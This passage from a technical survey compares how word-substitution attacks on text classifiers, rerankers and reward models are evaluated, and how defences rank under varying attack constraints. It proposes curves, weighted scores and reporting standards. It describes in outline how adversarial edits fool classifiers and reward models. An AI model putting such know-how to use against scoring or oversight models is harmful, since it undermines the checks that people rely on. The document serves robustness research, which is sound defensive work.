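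Within each dataset, these two methods ranked in the same order under TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack. All three attacks used the same word threshold of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings. This may explain why BERT-Attack didn't change the order here, although it did in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, whose paper lists no such threshold.

### Post-processing and clean accuracy

The second part of the defence by Hauser and colleagues is a post-processing step. It makes eight copies of each incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each at random, again leaving stop words unchanged, and adds up the model's scores. Together with augmentation, it reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News to 4.49% in the loosest setting and 0.99% in the strictest, and on Yelp to 5.04% and 0.71%.

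These figures aren't comparable with those for augmentation alone, because Hauser and colleagues attacked the model without post-processing, then applied post-processing to the finished adversarial texts. A real attacker would query the whole system and could keep searching until a text got past both the model and the post-processing. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that such an attack would still be difficult, but they didn't run it.

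The clean accuracy lost to post-processing can also change its rank as a defence. Without augmentation, post-processing lowered clean accuracy on AG News from 94.57% to 87.89%. Under TextFooler's usual constraints, that loss looks small beside the rise in accuracy under attack from 14.2% to about 78.8%. But in the strictest setting, undefended BERT keeps about 87.5%. A model with a clean accuracy of 87.89% could beat that by less than half a point even if every attack failed, and it would fall behind if 0.5% of them succeeded.

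This calculation assumes that the defender prepared for the loose attack and then faced the strict one. Post-processing with a stricter word threshold would use closer replacements and would probably reduce clean accuracy less.

### Masked inference under three recipes

Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, compared a new defence, RSMI, with several earlier ones. RSMI adds random noise inside the network and hides some of the words that most influence the prediction, so the classifier must rely on the rest of the text. RSMI then combines the results of many such runs.

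Moon and colleagues ran three attacks with TextAttack's default settings and didn't vary the constraints. But the defaults differ a lot in strictness from one attack to another, so the results give some idea of how well the ranking holds. The table shows BERT's accuracy on AG News.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 16.8% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
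| FreeLB | 95.0% | 24.4% | 48.2% | 84.1% |
| InfoBERT | 94.8% | 19.9% | 40.9% | 84.9% |
| SAFER | 93.7% | 46.3% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 93.9% | 54.9% | 66.0% | 80.1% |
| RSMI | 92.7% | 63.2% | 76.1% | 86.1% |

Data augmentation raised accuracy by 38.1 points under TextFooler but made practically no difference under BAE, whose recipe has a much stricter sentence threshold. Under BAE, SAFER and data augmentation fell behind FreeLB and InfoBERT, which also have the highest clean accuracy. Clean accuracy counts for more when few attacks succeed. The new order is uncertain because the gaps under BAE are small and each figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, but the loss of the 38-point advantage is far too large to be chance.

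RSMI came first under all three attacks, despite having the lowest clean accuracy. Part of its lead may come from its random masking, which Moon and colleagues themselves say makes it harder for an attack to find the best change. They averaged the scores instead of counting votes to reduce this effect. With voting, RSMI's accuracy under TextFooler would have been 85.4%.

### Disagreement between two papers

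Four of the defences appear in both comparisons. On IMDB, their order under TextFooler is almost reversed.

| Defence on BERT | Li and colleagues | Moon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 39.5% | 23.8% |
| FreeLB | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| InfoBERT | 19.2% | 26.4% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 19.0% | 32.0% |

Moon and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues added constraints that weakened the attacks. Those constraints could explain some of the disagreement, but differences in training are at least as plausible an explanation. Moon and colleagues trained each of the earlier defences three times and reported the best result. InfoBERT's three runs ranged from 0.5% to 26.4%, with an average of 12.0%, and FreeLB's ranged from 0.5% to 10.5%.

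The gap between InfoBERT's best and worst runs is larger than the gap between first and last place in either column. If each defence is trained only once, repeating the comparison could therefore change the winner, even with the same attack. RSMI's runs ranged only from 54.8% to 56.4%, so its lead over these two defences is much more secure.

Synonym lists may also have contributed. Moon and colleagues, who used each defence's default configuration, measured 46.3% for SAFER on AG News. This is much higher than the benchmark's 31.8%, but almost identical to Li and colleagues' result when they gave SAFER the attacker's synonyms.

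The comparison by Moon and colleagues doesn't include FreeLB++, the benchmark's strongest defence, because of a reported problem with reproducing it.

### Retrieved substitutions and reused attacks

A more recent comparison gives a more stable ranking, but it doesn't attack the defended models directly. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) built a dictionary of substitutions that had flipped a classifier's label in earlier attacks. Their defence looks up the words of an incoming text in this dictionary, reverses any substitutions it finds and takes a vote among the restored versions.

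Enhos and colleagues compared this method with four other defences for BERT on IMDB, using texts from four attacks (PWWS, BERT-Attack, TextFooler and TextBugger), each in one setting. They report F1, which combines precision and recall. Their own defence came first under three of the attacks and a close second under PWWS, behind RDE, which examines how much each word contributes to the sentiment. InfoBERT came last under all four attacks, and FreeLB was third or fourth.

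Enhos and colleagues reused adversarial texts from attacks on the undefended model, so they tested whether old attacks still work against a defended model, not whether an attacker could find new ones. FreeLB scored an F1 of 88.4 on the reused TextFooler texts, but when Li and colleagues attacked a FreeLB model directly on IMDB, its accuracy fell to 29.4%. The difference between F1 and accuracy is unlikely to explain such a large gap on its own.

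The dictionary also favours their own defence under TextFooler, where the defence scored 97.4, because they collected its substitutions with a modified version of that attack.

### Text-scoring models and larger searches

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) is about models that give texts a score instead of a label. Search engines use them to rank passages, and developers of large language models use them to rate answers during training. An attacker edits an irrelevant passage or a rejected answer until it scores higher than the relevant passage or the preferred answer.

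The next table shows attack success rates against rerankers, which sort the passages a search engine has already found. Each row is a differently trained version of the same 0.6-billion-parameter model. Only the attack in the third column of results resembles a word-substitution attack, since it replaces words with a language model's suggestions.

| Training | Typos and simple word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
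|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 21.1% |
| Against simple edits | 75.6% | 95.2% | 90.7% | 23.0% |
| Against gradient-guided swaps | 85.2% | 88.3% | 91.4% | 21.8% |
| Against insertions | 96.2% | 100% | 95.9% | 0.20% |
| Combined | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 0.32% |

Each specialised method worked best against the attack it had trained for. Training against insertions almost eliminated those attacks but left the model no more robust than the ordinary model to edits and swaps. The best defence therefore depends on the type of attack, as it did for BERT.

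Tamber and colleagues also varied the size of the search. In their main tests, they scored up to 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 texts in all. In a smaller search, they used 64 texts per step and 128 steps, for at most 8,192 texts. They used both searches to compare an ordinary retriever (a model that finds passages in a large collection) with one trained to resist simple edits. The second retriever's advantage looked much larger with the smaller search.

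A large search can also hide differences between retrievers. In the main tests, language-model swaps succeeded 100% of the time against every retriever, so the success rate couldn't be used to rank them. But the average number of edits needed ranged from 33.9 for the ordinary retriever to 44.0 for the one with combined training. Tamber and colleagues report both measures for this reason. Their experiment varies the search budget but not the similarity constraints, so it doesn't show whether requiring edits to preserve meaning more closely would change the ranking.

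### Rankings of models

Researchers have compared models less thoroughly than defences. Moon and colleagues also attacked larger models with TextFooler, again in one setting. Without a defence, T5-Large kept 61.5% accuracy on AG News, RoBERTa-Large 41.5% and BERT-Large 20.6%. On IMDB, BERT-Large kept the most accuracy, at 29.5%, and RoBERTa-Large the least, at 21.2%. With the RSMI defence, T5-Large kept the least on both datasets. The models' ranking therefore depended on the dataset and the defence, even though the attack's constraints stayed the same.

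The best evidence of a stable ranking comes from the exhaustive tests by Yang and colleagues, which don't depend on a search. On each dataset, BERT and the BiLSTM kept the same order at every tested budget. But those budgets allow changes to at most four words, and both models are old.

Newer models have had even less testing of this kind. Tamber and colleagues compared 1-, 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of a reward model, which rates a language model's answers. The 3-billion-parameter version was generally the hardest to fool, but attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as the models got larger. A larger model is therefore not always more robust, though the study tested each attack in only one setting.

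Formento and colleagues ran their sweeps only on Llama-3-8B, so the results don't rank models. No study appears to have compared the leading language models of 2026 as text classifiers under several word-substitution settings, so it is unknown whether their order would change as much as the order of BERT's defences.

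## Ways to report robustness across settings

The robustness ranking of two classifiers can change with the setting, so a percentage from one setting can mislead anyone choosing between them. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, including a shared standard setting and a score that needs no similarity threshold.

### One agreed setting

The benchmark by Li and colleagues tests every defence under the same attack limits. If everyone used its setting, a team could compare a new defence with published results without rerunning the old defences.

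Standardised robustness evaluation is most developed in image research. *RobustBench* (2020) ranks image classifiers using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and started with more than 120 evaluations. It was created because, in a literature of over 3,000 papers, it was often unclear whether a defence improved robustness or only made the usual attacks fail. RobustBench also includes results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. A text benchmark could similarly fix the constraints and allow any search method.

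But a test at one setting measures robustness only at that setting. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran AutoAttack on image classifiers with a range of limits on the size of the change. When they limited the overall size of the change, 17 of 20 defences on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, moved by at least five ranks as the limit varied. When they limited the largest change in any one pixel value, all ten models on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, moved by at least two ranks.

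An agreed setting for text has two further problems. Li and colleagues chose a different budget for each of their two datasets and give no rule for other datasets, so the first people to use a new one would have to run their own sweep. Two teams can also implement the same description differently. *perturber* (2026) addresses this with shared code for 68 named text alterations. Its developers argue that small differences between reimplementations make robustness figures incomparable. They also measured how well each alteration preserved meaning, which exposed two defects in the code.

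The agreed setting is still worth keeping despite both problems. It works well as a common reference point as long as the paper also reports other settings.

### A strict and a loose search space

Zhan and colleagues propose two standard search spaces because they think a single compromise space gives mediocre results for every purpose. They recommend the strict one for attacks that have to go unnoticed by people, and the loose one for evaluating robustness or producing training data. Testing in both takes only twice as much work as testing in one, and would show that TextFooler's rank among attacks depends on the space.

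However, the two spaces don't give lower and upper bounds on a classifier's robustness. Tighter constraints provably can't lower robust accuracy if both spaces draw candidates from the same source and the loose one relaxes every limit, but these two spaces use different sources.

Even then, results from two spaces may not show how classifiers rank between them. If classifier A leads in one space and B in the other, the ranking must change somewhere in between, but the results don't show where. If A leads in both, B could still lead under moderate constraints.

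### Curves and the area under them

A robustness curve shows the attack budgets at which the ranking of classifiers changes. Image researchers have recommended such curves for years, for example in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences. In the guide, they also serve as a check on the attack itself. A larger budget should make an attack succeed more often, and very large distortions should reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing. If either doesn't happen, the attack is probably flawed.

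The first check works for text too. The success rate that Formento and colleagues measured on SST2 fell when the cap on changed words rose from 10 to 20, which suggests either noise or a search that uses the higher cap poorly. The second check works only if all the constraints are loosened together. If the word threshold stays strict, an attack can run out of permitted replacements long before accuracy falls to the level of guessing.

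Curves are harder to rank than single figures, so some researchers summarise each curve by the area under it. For whole-word budgets, this means averaging robust accuracy over the budgets. The result depends on which budgets are included. In the invented example from the discussion of theory, where the two classifiers' curves crossed, classifier A withstands two to four changes on every text it gets right, while B fails immediately on some texts and withstands up to 12 changes on others.

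| Budgets in the average | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 words | 61.7% | 58.3% |
| 0 to 12 words | 28.5% | 38.5% |

A scores higher over the shorter range and B over the longer one, so the area still depends on an arbitrary choice, of a range rather than a single point. Scionis and colleagues avoid choosing the range by hand. They imagine a defence that does as well on each image as the best tested defence for that image, and extend the range until this imaginary defence fails on every image. Each real defence's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary defence's curve.

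This makes the range depend on which defences are compared. Adding a defence that withstands larger changes would extend the range and change every other defence's score. Scionis and colleagues therefore publish a fixed pool of defences to compare against. For text, the range could instead run up to a budget of 100% of the words, but that would give a lot of weight to budgets at which few altered texts keep their meaning.

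An area score also doesn't show whether two curves cross. Two of the CIFAR-10 defences have almost the same score, 60.4 and 59.5 out of 100. At AutoAttack's usual limit, the second keeps 71.1% accuracy and the first only 58.9%, but the order reverses at larger limits. Scionis and colleagues accept that an area doesn't show whether a defence does better against small changes or large ones, and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters to them. Areas are therefore useful for sorting a long list of defences, as long as the curves are printed too.

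### The smallest change that defeats a classifier

Another approach is to record, for each text, the smallest number of word changes that makes the classifier wrong. For a correctly classified text, this is one more than its robustness radius, so the whole budget curve can be computed from these records. If misclassified texts count as zero, the area under the curve, summed over all budgets from one word upwards, is the average number of changes withstood. This average is 2.8 for classifier A and 4.1 for B. B's is higher because of a few very robust texts.

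Finding the true minimum is usually infeasible, but every successful attack gives an upper limit on it. Scionis and colleagues run several attacks designed to find small changes and keep the smallest result for each image. The same rule works for text. If TextFooler needs six changes to a text and a genetic attack needs three, the recorded value is three.

A greedy attack can produce a budget curve from a single run if the budget only determines when the attack stops. TextFooler makes the same first four changes whether it may change four words or 17, so evaluators can record how many words each successful attack changed and calculate the accuracy under attack at every smaller budget. They can produce a curve for the query limit in the same way by recording the number of queries each successful attack used. Population-based attacks may search differently under each budget, so they need a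 separate run for each one.

The weakness of this approach is that "smallest" has several meanings. An attack that minimises the number of changed words will make one bad replacement instead of two good ones. Image research has the same problem, because there are several ways to measure the size of a change to an image. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, the defence that ranks first on CIFAR-10 under one of four measures is in the bottom half under the other three. For text, counting words makes sense only once the similarity thresholds are fixed, so robustness also needs to be plotted against those thresholds.

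### Weighted scores

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, combine results from several degrees of perturbation into one score, giving more weight to smaller changes because they assume these are more often valid. They argue that a single similarity filter can't suit every kind of alteration. A sentence with two typos might fail it, although people often write such sentences and readers understand them. When annotators judged texts from three kinds of attack, they found only 20.0% to 31.5% valid.

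Let θ₁ to θₙ be the robustness scores, ordered from the highest degree of perturbation to the lowest. The combined score is built up step by step:

V_t = β · V_{t−1} + (1 − β) · θ_t.

With β = 0.5, the lowest degree gets half the weight, the next a quarter, and so on. The table shows results from one of their tests on RoBERTa, in which a program altered the texts without querying the classifier. "Average" is the share of altered versions that the classifier labels correctly. "Worst case" is the share of texts for which it labels every version correctly.

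| Degree of perturbation | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 35.5 |
| 0.1 | 84.5 | 13.5 |
| 0.2 | 73.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 65.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 60.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 54.4 | 0.1 |
| Combined score | 82.7 | 21.4 |

The same classifier scores 82.7 for a typical alteration and 21.4 for the worst one. The worst-case score also depends on β. It would be 30.6 with β = 0.2 and 9.6 with β = 0.8. Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to emphasise heavily altered texts, but in their formula a smaller β gives those texts less weight. Anyone who reports the score should therefore include the values for each degree of alteration.

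The BODEGA score, from *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), does without a similarity threshold. It was designed for classifiers that detect misinformation, where it's hard to say how many words of a news story can change before the story loses its credibility. For each text,

score = success × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Success is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge how well one sentence conveys the meaning of another. Character similarity is one minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text. The final score is the average over all attacked texts, and a lower score means a more robust classifier. The CheckThat! 2024 competition used the score for five kinds of classification, according to *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), a paper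 on one of the entries.

Character similarity contributes little to judging synonyms. In "Perfect performance by the actor", replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" gives a character similarity of 0.82, and replacing it with "Dreadful" gives 0.79. Telling the two replacements apart therefore depends almost entirely on BLEURT.

Multiplying the parts also hides differences between attacks. On biased news articles, BAE scored 0.36 and PWWS 0.37, averaged over four classifiers. BAE changed 60% of the predictions with an average semantic similarity of 0.61, while PWWS changed 79% with a similarity of 0.48. If the formula squared the semantic part to give meaning more weight, BAE would score higher, at roughly 0.22 against 0.18. Using the score therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of threshold with an arbitrary choice of weights. According to *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*,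 finding proper weights or thresholds for each type of text would require a study with human annotators.

A high score doesn't guarantee a valid alteration. In a manual check of the 20 highest-scoring texts from each of four tasks, 14 of the 80 had changed so much in meaning that the original label might no longer apply. One attack changed a film's year in a claim from 1986 to 1987. This small edit makes a true claim false, so a fact-checking classifier should change its answer.

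### The attacker's aims

All these proposals assume that an altered text should stay close to the original. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations Be Imperceptible?*, a 2022 paper by largely the same team as Chen and colleagues, disputes this. It distinguishes four roles that adversarial texts can play in research and argues that each needs its own evaluation method.

The argument is convincing for spam. A spammer wants a message to pass the filter and still sell something. Nobody compares the message with an earlier draft, so the spammer has no reason to keep the two similar or even to write good English. A test with a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.9 would exclude many messages that a spammer would send and make the filter look safer than it is.

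Such an attacker may not use synonym swaps anyway. Chen and colleagues label each type of alteration by who is likely to produce it. They attribute synonyms to ordinary users, and typos and lookalike characters to both ordinary users and attackers. When testing how a classifier copes with ordinary variation in wording, average accuracy over many rewordings may be more informative than accuracy under attack, because nobody is searching for the worst case.

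*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends that researchers state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and justify the limits they set. This would settle some constraints directly, since a service that blocks accounts after 20 rejected messages suggests a query limit of about 20. But requiring that a message still make sense doesn't determine a cosine threshold, whether 0.84 or any other number, and many published classifiers have no single intended use. Researchers therefore still need a curve across settings, though the attacker's aims can show which constraints to test and which part of the curve matters most.

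### Why filtering afterwards isn't enough

For budgets in a greedy attack, as described above, a researcher can run one loose attack and get the results for each stricter setting by discarding the successes that break its rule. This method does not work for similarity thresholds.

Suppose an attack on "Perfect performance by the actor" stops at the first replacement that flips the label, and it tries replacing "Perfect" with "Dreadful" before "Spotless". Under loose rules, it stops at "Dreadful". A filter applied afterwards rejects that text, so the review counts as surviving the attack. If the same filter had run during the search, the attack would have skipped "Dreadful" and succeeded with "Spotless". TextFooler tests all the candidates for a word before choosing one, but it can still stop at a bad replacement for the first word before trying a good one for the second.

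Filtering a loose attack's successes through a stricter check can greatly overstate robustness. Suppose a loose attack succeeds on 80 of 100 correctly classified texts, and 20 of those successes pass the stricter check. Filtering gives a success rate of 20%. If a new search under the stricter rules would find valid alternatives for 15 of the 60 texts whose successes failed the check, the rate should be at least 35%, and filtering would overstate accuracy under attack by at least 15 points.

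Successful attacks from the old run that pass the filter are still worth keeping. Each one proves that the classifier is vulnerable on that text in the stricter setting, and a greedy search under the stricter rules can miss some of them. The best estimate counts a text as vulnerable if either the new run or the filtered old run produced a successful attack on it.

### A worked design

The main practical objection to testing many settings is the number of runs, since five values for each of three constraints give 5³ = 125 combinations. The following design for AG News covers the most informative combinations. Every run uses TextFooler's search with the 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings and compares the whole altered text with the original.

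| Constraint | Strict corner | Reference | Loose corner | Other values on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 5% | 20% | 40% | 10%, 30% |
| Word threshold (cosine) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Sentence threshold (USE, cosine) | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85, 0.95 |

The reference setting is one point. Each of the three curves adds four points, because it already includes the reference value, and the corners add two:

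1 + 3 × 4 + 2 = 15 settings.

The reference run can supply the whole budget curve if it allows changes to 40% of the words and records how many changes each successful attack needed. This saves four runs and leaves 11. At 357 queries per text, the average that Jin and colleagues reported for TextFooler on AG News, 11 runs on 1,000 texts take about 3.9 million queries per classifier. The same method reduces the full grid from 125 runs to 25, or about 8.9 million queries, which is practical for a model the size of BERT. For a large commercial language model, the 11-run design may be the only realistic option.

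Because all the settings share the same candidates, any text allowed in the strict corner is allowed everywhere, and the loose corner allows every text that any other setting does. Robust accuracy in all 125 combinations must therefore lie between its values at the two corners. If those two values are close, more runs would add little. If robust accuracy drops much more from the reference to the loose corner than the three curves suggest, the constraints are interacting, and the full grid is worth running.

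A team should also run a second, stronger search at the reference setting and both corners, which brings the total to 14 runs. A text counts as surviving only if both searches fail. With a genetic attack at about 3,500 queries per text, these three runs would take 10.5 million queries, more than all the others together, so the team might use fewer texts for them. Human readers should also label a sample of the successful attacks from the same three settings, to estimate how many are real mistakes by the classifier.

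Scionis and colleagues describe a way to use fewer queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. They first test the new defence with a set of attacks that needs few queries. If its curve already lies below the established defence's curve from the full set, they can reject it, since more queries could only lower its curve further. In their example, this takes 4,000 queries per image instead of 12,000. A new defence that looks better under the first set of attacks must still be tested with the full set.

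### Sampling error

Differences between points on a curve can be due to chance. If a classifier has accuracy p under attack on n randomly chosen texts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 500 texts and 1.6 with 1,000. The 95% margin of error is about twice as large, at 4.4 and 3.1 points. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 9,600 texts. Running an attack twice on the same 500 texts averages out randomness in the attack but doesn't make the sample larger.

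Testing both classifiers on the same texts makes comparisons more precise. Suppose A keeps 52% accuracy under attack and B keeps 48%, each on 1,000 texts. If the texts were separate samples, the margin of error for the difference would be 4.4 points, so A's four-point lead could be due to chance. If the texts are the same, only those where the two classifiers' results differ affect the comparison. If only A is still correct under attack on 120 texts and only B on 80, the margin is 2.8 points, and A's lead is probably real.

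With 15 settings, one or two crossings could easily appear by chance between equally robust classifiers. A paper should claim a crossing only if each classifier leads by more than the margin of error somewhere on the curve. These margins also leave out differences between training runs, which can be much larger. InfoBERT's runs, for example, ranged from 0.5% to 26.4% on IMDB. Comparing training methods therefore requires several trained copies of each model as well as enough texts.

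### What a report must state

Zhan and colleagues complain that papers describe their search spaces in too little detail and don't explain why they chose a threshold such as 0.85. Morris mentions four groups of constraints: meaning, grammar, overlap with the original and whether the text looks suspicious. A report should list its constraints in each group and write "none" where there aren't any, so that readers can tell a missing constraint from an unreported one. The table shows what another team would need to reproduce the reference setting above.

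| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Search method and code | TextFooler's search; toolkit version and all changes to the recipe |
| Candidate source and limit | Counter-fitted embeddings, 50 nearest neighbours |
| Word threshold | Cosine of at least 0.7 |
| Sentence threshold and scale | At least 0.90, cosine (not angular) |
| Encoder and amount of text | Universal Sentence Encoder, version 3, whole text |
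| Reference text | The original, at every step |
| Budget | 20% of words, rounded down |
| Query limit | None |
| Grammar and word rules | Same part of speech; named list of protected stop words; no grammar checker |
| Exemptions | None for short texts |
| When the rules apply | During the search |
| Sample | 1,000 random test texts; clean accuracy on the same texts |
| Classifier | Model version, training data and number of training runs |

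Some of these seemingly minor details affect the results. For a nine-word sentence, a 10% budget allows no changes if the attack rounds down and one if it rounds up. With the same thresholds, the choice of reference text alone changed TextFooler's success rate on AG News by 60 points.

Authors should also publish the outcome, altered text, number of words changed and number of queries for each text in each run. Other researchers could then calculate areas under curves, weighted scores or paired margins of error, and have readers check the altered texts from successful attacks, without repeating the attack.
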